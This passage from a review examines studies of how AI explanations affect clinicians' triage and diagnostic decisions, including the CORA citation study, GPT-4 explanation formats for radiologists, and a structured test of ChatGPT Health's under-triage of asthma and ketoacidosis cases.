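Most of Rahman and colleagues' interviewees said an explanation would prompt them to examine the patient. Ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on, such as a trend in breathing rate. Length of stay was less welcome, and one senior nurse said that listing it adds little because everyone knows patients who stay longer are at greater risk of complications. A junior nurse wanted the tool to name sepsis as the likely problem, instead of just reporting a high temperature or heart rate.

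In the sepsis study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would next collect more information at the bedside, such as by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help, or by using ultrasound. The model did not have access to the results of either test. Several clinicians also wanted to see how ill the patient looked, which the simulation did not allow.

An explanation can be easy to understand without being much help with the decision. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, tested this in Pavia, Italy, with five emergency specialists and five infectious disease specialists. Their models predicted whether patients with COVID-19 needed hospital care or could go home, which makes this the closest of these studies to triage. Each specialist rated three kinds of explanation for ten past patients:

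- a SHAP list of factors;
- a decision tree, which leads to the prediction through a series of if-then steps;
- a Bayesian network, a model whose own structure of linked probabilities serves as the explanation.

Explanations that scored higher for clarity generally scored higher for usefulness too, with correlations above 0.45. But for emergency specialists looking at decision trees, the correlation was only 0.17 and could easily have been due to chance.

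In the explanation for the woman with asthma, "breathing rate 26" is clear but not new to the triage nurse, who has just counted it. The line about her inhaler gives the nurse something to ask about.

### When two explanations conflict

Rahman and colleagues also showed their interviewees two lists of three factors for the same alert, each made with a different attribution method. For one patient, the vital sign that had triggered the alarm was at the top of the first list and missing from the second. For another patient, both lists included the vital sign but ranked it differently. The clinicians were not very concerned about these conflicts, as long as the alert was accurate. Three of them said different explanations could lead to the same clinical decision. A senior nurse said they would probably always take an alert seriously, even if the explanation wasn't great, and then work out what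 was wrong with the patient.

This attitude is reasonable if every alert leads to the same bedside check. Conflicting lists matter more when they would lead the nurse to check different things first, such as the airway or the blood pressure.

The requirement for accuracy is hard to apply at the bedside, where nobody yet knows whether an alert is accurate. Every alert in the study was correct because the researchers had chosen the cases that way, so the study can't show how clinicians would react to conflicting explanations of a false alarm, or whether the conflict would help them recognise the alarm as false.

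Clinicians may then fall back on whether the explanation agrees with their own reasoning, but this is weak evidence that the model is right. In an invented example, 60 of every 100 alerts are correct. The explanations mostly list abnormal vital signs, which a nurse would also notice, so they agree with her reasoning for 54 of the 60 correct alerts and 30 of the 40 false ones. When an explanation agrees with her reasoning, the alert is therefore correct about 64% of the time, compared with 60% for all alerts.

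| | Explanation agrees with her reasoning | Explanation does not agree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert is correct | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Alert is false | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

When the explanation agrees with the nurse, the alert is correct in 54 of 84 cases, or about 64%, up from 60% before she read it. Agreement would be strong evidence only if it were rare for false alarms, and there is little reason to expect that. The nurse and the model often rely on the same measurements, so a loose oxygen sensor can mislead both.

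Disagreement is more informative in this example, since the chance that the alert is correct falls to 6 in 16, or about 38%. The nurse still can't tell from the disagreement who is wrong, so she should reassess the patient. Rahman and colleagues found some of this in their interviews, where conflicting explanations made clinicians examine the output more critically.

A record of past performance is better evidence than agreement, and 11 of the 14 interviewees said their trust would depend on things like repeated use, consistent results and what later happened to patients. But a triage nurse often never learns how a patient's visit ended, so personal experience may be a poor way to build that record.

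### How the reader and the situation change the reading

Rahman and colleagues' interviewees expected junior staff to need explanations more than senior staff. Zhu and colleagues observed how 12 participants behaved, using screen recordings. The nine seniors inspected points on the risk curve about 2.1 times on average, compared with 0.6 times for the three juniors. Seniors also moved more often between the patient's history and current results. The researchers conclude that experts were testing the model's logic, while juniors used the display to structure their own analysis.

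Some of the extra inspection in those recordings may have been an effort to make sense of the chart, which several participants found messy or overwhelming. The experience labels are also doubtful. The paper defines juniors as people with up to five years of experience, but its figures imply that all three recorded juniors worked at one hospital, where only one participant had that little experience. The other two were probably that hospital's two nurses, who each had 11 to 15 years. The comparison may therefore be partly between doctors and nurses.

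The other studies don't show a simple effect of experience either. In the sepsis study, how clinicians used the tool did not appear to vary with seniority, and the two who always accepted some part of the recommendation were both attending physicians, the most senior group. In Pavia, agreement with the model tended to rise with years of experience, but ten people are too few to establish a trend.

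Specialty seems to affect which explanation format clinicians prefer. The infectious disease specialists in Pavia preferred the SHAP list in 72% of cases. The emergency specialists were more divided, preferring SHAP in 44% and the decision tree in 36%. One emergency specialist said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts doctors in his field use. Triage nurses might like the tree for the same reason, since the Emergency Severity Index is also a sequence of decision points, but the study included no nurses. In the AICare study, an obstetrician wanted the risk at particular weeks of pregnancy, such as week 28 or 34, because obstetricians plan care around those weeks.

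None of these studies tested time pressure directly. The best clue comes from two of the Pavia specialists, whom researchers timed as they thought aloud. They spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP list, 20 to 30 seconds on each Bayesian network and more than 30 seconds on each decision tree. Talking probably slowed them down, but even 17 seconds is a noticeable part of a short triage assessment. Half of Rahman and colleagues' interviewees wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. A junior nurse said that a tool giving clear direction would help most when there was too much to think about. Nurses also have the least time to check the tool at those moments.

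Clinicians are more open to advice when a case is unfamiliar or complicated. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, five clinicians considered a sepsis case. They were sceptical of AI advice on the first fluids and antibiotics, which follow standard protocols, but more receptive to advice on later fluids and the choice of vasopressor. The paper presents this only as an illustration because the group was small. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* reports similar friction over routine sepsis decisions, and adds that many clinicians saw cases as straightforward even though the researchers had selected them for their complexity. A hospital that wanted to show explanations only for difficult cases would first have to decide who judges which cases are difficult. Showing clinicians what their peers had done led many of them to second-guess their first choice.

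The three clinicians in the "consider" group of the sepsis study followed the tool mainly when they were unsure. One of them, undecided about a patient with slightly low blood pressure, was content to follow the AI's recommendation, but firmly rejected its advice on another patient. Following the tool when unsure seems sensible, but an unsure clinician has no settled view to compare with the explanation. In the Pavia sessions, the cases the model got wrong also seemed harder for people. If that is common, clinicians will rely on a tool most in the cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

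### What clinicians say and what they do

*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* notes that clinicians say they want to understand how models make predictions, and they tend to rate explanations highly. In the sepsis study, adding the list of factors to the written recommendation raised the tool's usefulness rating by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale, and the rating of its effect on their confidence by 1.08 points. Yet participants chose the treatment that the model recommended about 42% of the time, with or without an explanation. When they hadn't seen the recommendation, they chose that treatment 33% of the time, a difference of two decisions out of the 24 in each condition. Everyone saw the displays in the same order, so growing familiarity with the tool may account for some of the better ratings.

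The AICare study found a similar gap. When participants used the tool, their average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

Clinicians may also overestimate how well they understand an explanation. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that 25 of 33 studies reported better understanding with explanations, but many of these relied on clinicians' own ratings. One reviewed study that tested comprehension found that the results often differed from what clinicians believed they had understood.

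Interviews are even weaker evidence of how clinicians will behave in the future. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once clinicians trust its predictions. That may well be true, but their interviewees were predicting their own behaviour. Eleven had used only decision support without AI, the other three had used no computerised decision support, and the researchers did not follow them over time.

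The gap between attitude and behaviour was largest in a study from Pavia. Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and the specialists knew that some would be. They still agreed with 86% of the predictions on average. There were 100 assessments, 50 of which involved a wrong prediction, so the specialists accepted a wrong prediction at least 36 times. The two who had described themselves as sceptical of AI each agreed 90% of the time.

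The true rate of over-reliance may be lower than this suggests. The study counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done with the patient during the pandemic, but in a borderline case either choice might have been defensible. The study also can't show whether the explanations persuaded the specialists, because they gave their opinion only after seeing all three explanations and there was no comparison group that saw none. But one of the two specialists who thought aloud spent longer on the patient's details when the prediction was wrong, which suggests he found those cases harder, and he still agreed with nine of the ten predictions, including at least four of the five wrong ones.

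## How explanations change the decisions clinicians make

The Pavia study couldn't show whether its explanations changed anyone's decision. To find this out, researchers can record clinicians' judgements before and after the advice, which shows who changed their mind and in which direction. They can also randomly assign clinicians to different displays, which shows whether the display itself made a difference. Two of the main experiments from 2026 each used only one of these methods, which makes their results easy to misread.

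### Measuring a change of mind

When a clinician's judgement is a number, researchers usually measure the weight of advice, which is how far the clinician moved towards the tool's figure:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

Suppose a triage nurse puts the chance that a woman with asthma will need admission at 20%. The tool's estimate is 60%, and the nurse revises hers to 30%. She has moved 10 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight she gave the tool's advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. The average weight in experiments on advice is about 0.3, according to *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023).

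The weight of advice doesn't depend on whether the advice was correct. A nurse who fully adopts a suggested figure scores 1 whether the figure is right or wrong.

When the judgement is a choice between answers, researchers can count the two cases separately. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use a pair of measures from Schemmer and colleagues. Adoption of correct advice, or relative AI reliance (RAIR), covers the cases in which the clinician started out wrong and the tool was right:

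$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the clinician switched to the tool's right answer}}{\text{cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and the tool was right}}$$

Resistance to incorrect advice, or relative self-reliance (RSR), covers the opposite situation:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases in which the clinician kept the right answer}}{\text{cases in which the clinician was right at first and the tool was wrong}}$$

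Ideally, adoption and resistance would both be 100%. A clinician who always follows the tool has perfect adoption and no resistance, and one who never looks at it has the reverse. Neither measure includes cases where the clinician and the tool were both right or both wrong at the start.

### What average accuracy hides

Most studies report how often clinicians were right with and without a tool. These figures depend on both how clinicians respond to advice and how accurate the tool is. In a hypothetical example, nurses make 1,000 triage decisions and get 700 right unaided. They adopt correct advice 60% of the time and resist incorrect advice 60% of the time. The tool's mistakes are unrelated to the nurses' mistakes.

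| | Tool is right 90% of the time | Tool is right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse wrong, tool right | 270 | 210 |
| Wrong decisions corrected (60%) | 162 | 126 |
| Nurse right, tool wrong | 70 | 210 |
| Right decisions overturned (40%) | 28 | 84 |
| Right decisions at the end | 834 | 742 |

The nurses treat advice the same way in both columns, but one tool raises accuracy by 13 points and the other by four. A hospital with the weaker tool would see accuracy rise from 70% to 74%, but would not see that 84 patients got a worse decision than the nurse would have made alone. If most of those 84 errors were under-triage and most of the 126 corrections were of over-triage, the tool could have made the department more dangerous while raising its average accuracy.

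### Trust and influence can move separately

Researchers often ask clinicians how much they trust a tool because that is much easier than working out whether they relied on it sensibly. Two earlier experiments measured both trust and influence and got opposite results.

Laxar and colleagues gave 32 anaesthesia and intensive care physicians in Vienna up to four hours to work through the records of 59 critically ill patients. For each patient, the physicians estimated the chance of surviving with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, revised their own, and chose between intensive and palliative care. The researchers randomised which of two interfaces each physician saw for each patient. Both interfaces showed the same predefined survival estimates, but one added a graphic of influential factors. The physicians believed that two AI systems were available.

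The weight of advice was 0.35 without the explanation and 0.31 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But when the researchers asked the physicians months later how much they had trusted each system, those who remembered gave median ratings of 4 out of 10 for the one without explanations and 7 for the one with them. The explanation seems to have increased physicians' trust in the system but not its influence on their decisions.

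The explanation mixed real and fictional factors, and the researchers generated all the values at random. Some physicians questioned what it showed, which may have reduced its influence. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether the mere presence of an explanation sways people who are short of time, but it provides little evidence about how a good explanation would affect them. Laxar and colleagues designed the study to detect a difference of 0.2, so they could have missed a small effect.

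The physicians kept their original estimate in 30% of cases. In the rest, the median weight was 0.5, which suggests that many settled halfway between their own estimate and the computer's. Overall, the median final estimate was four percentage points closer to the advice. Even this small shift could matter for a borderline patient. In the study's statistical model, a patient had an even chance of intensive care when the physician put survival at about 51%, and each extra point multiplied the odds of admission by 1.16. Four extra points would therefore raise the chance of admission from 50% to about 64%.

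Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*, found the reverse. Their 28 participants, 20 of them nurses, estimated the chance that a patient would soon have a heart attack. Each assessed two patients online, one with only a prediction and one with a prediction and an explanation. The explanation coloured the past diagnoses that had influenced the prediction, marked missing diagnoses that would have changed it, and summarised both in writing. The prediction influenced participants more when it was explained, with a median weight of advice of 0.31, compared with 0 without the explanation. Neither stated trust nor the gain in confidence differed significantly. Several participants disliked the explanation, and one doctor said it made the decision "a lengthy and arduous process".

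Panigutti and colleagues tested this apparent benefit of explanations only with correct predictions. Every patient went on to have a heart attack, so any move towards the advice was an improvement. The study can't show whether the explanation would have been just as persuasive for a wrong prediction. Their formula also ignores the direction of a change. A nurse who lowered her estimate from 60% to 40% after the tool predicted a heart attack would score 0.5, as if she had moved halfway towards the prediction.

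The designs may explain why the two studies disagree. The Vienna physicians got a survival probability with or without an explanation, and they could average it with their own estimate without understanding it. Panigutti and colleagues' tool predicted that the patient would have a heart attack but gave no probability. Without an explanation, participants had little to weigh, and at least half of them didn't change their answers.

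Reviews of the field mostly count changes in attitude. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust reported a positive effect, seven had mixed results, one found no effect and one found a negative effect. Results for decision-making were similar, with 23 positive out of 34. Only six studies examined safety, of which two found a benefit and two found harm. More trust is useful only if the tool is trustworthy, so the 24 positive results for trust are weak evidence that explanations led to better care.

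Some areas have hardly any evidence about how explanations affect decisions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for bedside imaging. Only two showed explanations to users, and none tested whether the users understood the explanations or decided differently because of them.

### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues directly measured whether physicians' decisions changed after seeing output from their tool CORA, which answers dermatology questions with a language model and shows the passages it cites from guidelines and a textbook. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each one, the physician chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and citations, rated whether each citation supported that answer, and made a final choice.

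Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

| First answer | Right at the end | Wrong at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 498 | 23 | 521 |
| Wrong | 110 | 105 | 215 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

Physicians first got 215 decisions wrong. CORA was right in 171 of these, and physicians switched to its answer in 110, so they adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these, so they resisted incorrect advice 64.6% of the time. As Chanda and colleagues point out, resistance would have been close to zero if physicians had deferred blindly, so they were exercising some judgement.

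Physicians abandoned 23 right answers, but CORA was wrong in only 17 of those cases. By the study's definitions, the physicians in the other six cases must have abandoned a right answer that CORA shared. They may have misread the screen or had second thoughts. People sometimes change an answer for reasons unrelated to the advice, and researchers can't subtract those changes unless a comparison group reconsiders each question without advice.

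The averages conceal a large difference between citations that looked supportive and citations that didn't.

| Situation | At least one citation seemed to support CORA's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

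Physicians gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 decisions when a wrong answer seemed to have support, and in two of 25 when it seemed to have none. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage can be about the right disease or drug without containing the fact that settles the question. The handbook citation about the asthma patient's oxygen level in the earlier example has this fault.

It was reasonable for the physicians to rely on the citations. Among decisions where only the physician or only CORA was right, CORA was right in 121 of the 144 where a citation seemed supportive, so changing one's answer was usually the better choice. CORA was also right in 50 of the 75 such decisions without apparent support. There the physicians were arguably too reluctant to change their answers, since they kept 33 wrong answers and gave up only two right ones. By these counts, CORA alone would have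 been right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, which is better than the physicians did with its help.

In triage, though, the 15 lost answers might matter more than the 33 missed corrections, depending on which patients they concerned, and exam questions can't show that.

The link between perceived support and changed answers is an association, because physicians rated the citations themselves and the researchers did not randomly assign good or bad ones. Physicians gave their ratings after seeing CORA's answer, so those already coming round to it may have rated the citation more generously, despite a reminder above each rating to judge the citation separately from the answer. Hard questions could also have led to both shaky first answers and generous ratings. The rate of resistance to apparently supported wrong answers is based on only 23 decisions, and its 95% confidence interval runs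 from 17% to 53%, though even the upper end is well below 92%.

Research cited by Chanda and colleagues gives some reason to suspect that citations persuade people. In that research, citations raised non-experts' stated trust in a language model's answers even when the citations were random. To settle whether citations also persuade clinicians, researchers would need an experiment that pairs both right and wrong answers with supporting citations, merely related citations, or no citations.

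CORA's display was also unusual because it highlighted the relevant sentences, hid the names of the sources, and made physicians rate every passage before they could continue. A nurse in a busy department might never open a citation's link. The cited text would then be less likely to mislead her, but just seeing the citation might still reassure her.

### Step-by-step reasoning, lists and bare answers

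In the other large experiment with clinicians from 2026, the researchers did assign the format of the explanation at random. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The other three groups saw output from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

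- a diagnosis with little or no explanation, about 63 words long on average;
- a differential diagnosis, which here meant the five likeliest conditions in order, each with a short justification;
- a chain of thought, in which the model reasoned step by step towards one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a diagnosis with little explanation. Seeing the list of five did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone.

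Asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its diagnoses, so the groups didn't receive equally accurate advice. This makes the evidence for written reasoning weaker than it appears.

| What radiologists saw | Model's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% of cases | 81% to 90% | 25% to 31% |
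| Differential diagnosis | 65% of cases | 75% to 88% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% of cases | 91% to 94% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases with correct and incorrect explanations.)

Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways. In a regression that controlled for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were right, radiologists still did best with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers also analyzed only the cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer, and the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. The researchers argue that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the model's help mattered most. That is possible, but those are also the cases in which the model gave one group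 a right diagnosis and another a wrong one.

The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but the table supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists repeated a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, and about as often with almost no explanation. The comparisons are rough, because GPT-4 was wrong in only four to seven cases per format, and the cases differed between formats. Adoption and resistance can't be calculated, because the radiologists didn't record a first answer and some who gave the model's diagnosis would have reached it alone.

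The list of five did worst in the way that matters most for safety, because radiologists mostly gave GPT-4's first diagnosis even when it was wrong. The first diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 cases, and in three of those the right one was further down the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so people stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. A list of possible diagnoses is supposed to keep a doctor's mind open, so this result counts somewhat against designing displays around alternatives.

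Errors in the explanation had surprisingly little effect on radiologists' diagnoses. When the model gave a correct diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 94.0% of the time if the explanation contained errors and 90.8% of the time if it didn't. Perhaps they already knew the answer and skimmed the explanation. In this format, the model never gave a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, which is the combination closest to a mismatched explanation.

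### Clinicians and people without clinical training

Radiologists can compare a fluent written explanation with their own view of a scan. An experiment on skin images, led by Orson Xu of Columbia University and published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, included people who had no such view. It had nearly 800 participants, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while primary care physicians had the harder task of listing possible diagnoses for a skin disease.

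Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes four displays: a prediction with a confidence level, similar images, a heat map of the important parts of the image, and an explanation written by a language model. All the explanation methods improved lay people's average accuracy, largely because they deferred to a model that was usually right.

The written explanation had the strongest effect on lay people, whether the AI was right or wrong. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that it raised their accuracy by 13.4% when the AI was right and lowered it by 21.1% when the AI was wrong. A wrong prediction without an explanation lowered accuracy by 14.6%. If these figures are percentage points, the written explanation helps lay people on average only when the AI is right more than about 61% of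 the time. The written explanation also made lay people more confident in their wrong answers. Zewe adds that they found vague or generic explanations more convincing, perhaps because such explanations give a reader little to check.

Physicians resisted wrong advice much better. Their accuracy rose by 25.8% with the prediction alone and by 17.7% with the written explanation. Zewe writes that they performed best without an explanation, but DHInsights notes that the difference was not statistically significant, so the result does not show that the explanation helped. The physicians' confidence did become a better guide to whether they were right. That could be useful in triage, where a nurse who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague.

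Training seems the obvious reason for the gap between the two groups, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the question's difficulty and form, because the groups did different tasks. According to Xu, clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This fits the experiment's finding that the people who did worst unaided deferred most. Columbia DBMI describes the effect as fading sharply with clinical training, "though not completely", which is more cautious than the claim that clinicians were immune.

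NHS 111 call handlers fall between lay people and physicians, because they are not clinicians but do the same kind of work every day. If a language model gave them a written rationale, the lay results might predict their behaviour better than the physicians' results. None of these experiments tested call handlers, though Panigutti and colleagues' participants included one ambulance call dispatcher.

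Specialists may get more from an explanation that uses their own vocabulary. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) found that adding explanations to an AI's output raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates for patients with and without the disease.) The dermatologists also fixed their eyes on more points when they disagreed with the AI or judged a complex lesion, a sign of greater mental effort. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists' trust and confidence both rose when the system explained its classification in words and by marking regions of the image.

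A dermatologist can look at the marked region and see whether the feature is there. A triage nurse can similarly check whether a patient is "speaking in short phrases", but she can't check a statement about how similar patients usually fare by observing the patient.

### Judging before or after seeing the advice

The Vienna study, Panigutti and colleagues' study and the CORA study all had participants commit to an answer before seeing the tool's. Researchers need that first answer to measure a change, but asking for it may also change how people respond. A physician who has just chosen an answer has already read the case and has a position to defend. In the skin experiment, people deferred more to the model when its explanation came first.

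Live triage tools usually work differently from the experiments. The nurse using the risk score described by Levin and colleagues sees a suggested level within seconds and may not have chosen one herself. She might follow a wrong suggestion more readily than the CORA physicians did, so their 64.6% resistance rate could overstate how often she would resist one, even apart from the differences in task and profession.

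Early advice has advantages too. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic support in which suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but did little when they saw them afterwards. This is consistent with the skin experiment, because people give early advice more weight, which helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. Zewe reports that the researchers favour asking people for their own hypothesis first, then using the AI to point out other possibilities. That is sensible when wrong advice is dangerous, but with a very accurate tool it may sacrifice some of the benefit.

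### How often the tool is wrong

The experiments exposed clinicians to very different amounts of bad advice, and this alone makes their headline results hard to compare.

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | First answer recorded | Comparison with little or no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panigutti and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes |
| Chanda and colleagues | About 12.5% of decisions | Yes | No |
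| Spitzer and colleagues | 20% to 35%, depending on format | No | Yes |
| Bergomi and colleagues | 50% | No | No |

Laxar and colleagues don't fit in the table, because a survival estimate of, say, 40% isn't simply right or wrong for one patient.

An explanation that makes people follow the tool more will look helpful in a study near the top of this table and harmful in one near the bottom. Participants' expectations also differed. The Pavia specialists knew that some predictions would be wrong, while Chanda and colleagues didn't mention in their invitation that CORA would sometimes make mistakes.

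More accurate tools also make resistance harder to study. Only 23 of CORA's 736 decisions involved a physician who was right and a wrong answer that seemed to have support. At that rate, collecting 100 such decisions would take about 3,200 in total, and a more accurate tool would require even more. Hospitals face the same difficulty when they try to learn from their own records, and they also rarely know what a nurse thought before seeing the screen.

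## When the explanation points to a different care pathway from the recommendation

Sometimes a tool's explanation gives staff a reason to doubt its recommendation. Suppose the woman with asthma calls an advice line that uses a language model, and the tool recommends a clinic visit the next day. Its written rationale includes the fact that she has used her reliever inhaler eight times with little relief, which is a reason to send her to hospital that night. A nurse who reads both the recommendation and the rationale can notice the conflict without knowing how the model works.

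### Three situations that are easy to confuse

Three different situations may make a nurse feel that a reason "doesn't fit". In each row of this invented example, the tool recommends a clinic visit tomorrow.

| Situation | Explanation on the screen | What the nurse can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation contradicts the recommendation | "Eight doses of reliever with little relief. Speaking in short phrases." | The recommendation doesn't follow from the evidence beside it |
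| The explanation supports the recommendation, but the nurse favours another pathway | "Mild wheeze, no fever, has her inhaler at home." | The nurse has information that the tool lacks, or weighs the facts differently |
| The facts fit two pathways | "Some relief from the inhaler, still wheezing, speaks in full sentences." | Either pathway may be defensible |

Only the top row shows a mismatched explanation, one whose evidence supports a different care pathway from the tool's recommendation. Such mismatches can arise because an explanation need not reflect what produced the answer, as the faithfulness tests showed. They are probably most common in systems where one model makes the recommendation and another writes the explanation.

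When the nurse disagrees with an explanation that is consistent with the recommendation, software that compared the two would find nothing wrong. Only what she heard on the call can reveal the error. When the facts fit two pathways, two good nurses might disagree about whether there is a mismatch.

Researchers have started to write rules for sorting these cases. The scoring guide in *TRIAGE* (2026), a study of language models that predict patients' risk, has reviewers rate a rationale's consistency with the model's prediction from 1 to 5. They rate its medical correctness separately, so a medically sound rationale can score 1 for consistency and a false one can score 5.

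*CARE-Bench* (2026) tests triage advice written for patients. If an answer recommends two levels of action for the same condition, the coder records the more urgent one and marks the answer as mixed. Advice to go to hospital *if* a symptom appears doesn't count as urgent when the patient doesn't have that symptom. Such advice is safety-netting, which means telling a patient which changes should make them seek help again, and how. Without this exception, almost any careful rationale for staying at home would look mismatched with the recommendation.

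### The ChatGPT Health test

The best-known examples of mismatched explanations come from a consumer product. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give members of the public guidance on their health, including how soon to see a clinician. Within weeks the company reported about 40 million daily users, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026).

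*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of the product two days after its launch. The researchers wrote 30 patient scenarios across 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as vital signs and blood tests, which made 60 vignettes. They then made 16 variants of each vignette by changing the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative remarked on how serious the problem was, and whether there was a barrier such as poor insurance. This produced 960 responses.

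Three physicians set the correct level for each vignette. The results below are for the half of the vignettes that had a single correct level.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

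ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of its 64 responses to emergencies, each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. Of these 33 responses, 28 concerned a man with asthma who had used his reliever inhaler four times without relief. The other five concerned a man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

Some of the asthma explanations named a warning sign and then discounted it. One described the man's slightly raised carbon dioxide as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast enough to lower their carbon dioxide, so a raised level can mean they are tiring. But the model also wrote that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" and that he was "still speaking in full sentences". For the man with diabetes, some explanations correctly identified "early" or "mild"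 ketoacidosis and still recommended outpatient care, although ketoacidosis is by definition an emergency.

These explanations are mismatched with their recommendations, but some of the other under-triaged responses may have had explanations that matched. When the asthma vignette gave only symptoms, ChatGPT Health called the attack "not clearly life-threatening right now". That explanation supports the recommendation to wait, though the physicians who set the correct level disagreed with that recommendation. The article quotes examples but does not count how many of the 33 explanations mentioned a warning sign but discounted it. Mount Sinai claimed in its announcement that the tool "often" recognised dangerous findings and still reassured the patient, but gave no number.

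The other 30 vignettes had two acceptable levels, so they resemble cases where the facts fit two pathways. When both a visit within 48 hours and the emergency department were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. Only three of 480 responses fell below the lowest level the physicians considered safe. Adding a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" increased shifts between levels from 3.3% to 13.3% of responses. Just over half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care.

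A warning elsewhere on the screen can also conflict with the recommendation. For a vignette about a man with suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the vignette had no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal blood tests. Normal blood tests are of little use in judging suicide risk, and the recommended level of care was the same in both versions. The banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts.

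The 52% figure comes from four vignettes based on two scenarios, each repeated 16 times with small changes, so it doesn't estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. The researchers also tried four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery), and the tool didn't under-triage the patient in any of those 128 responses. They suggest that the tool fails when urgency depends on how an illness is developing. That is plausible for asthma, but two scenarios are weak evidence for a general pattern.

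The test used imagined patients, and no clinician reviewed the advice because the product is meant for the public to use directly. The test shows that a widely used tool can write explanations that do not match its recommendations, but it does not show whether a triage nurse would have caught them.

### Did forced answer choices cause the failures?

The prompt required an explanation of up to 150 words, then one letter from A to D, then a confidence rating. The model had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that this format caused some of the failures.

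Their strongest evidence comes from one asthma case of their own, which they gave to five models 25 times in each format.

| Model | Recommended emergency care when forced to choose a letter | Recommended emergency care in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
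| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For three of the five models, the letter would have been seriously misleading. This matters because hospitals and advice lines usually sort their queues by level, and their software can't use a written paragraph to sort patients.

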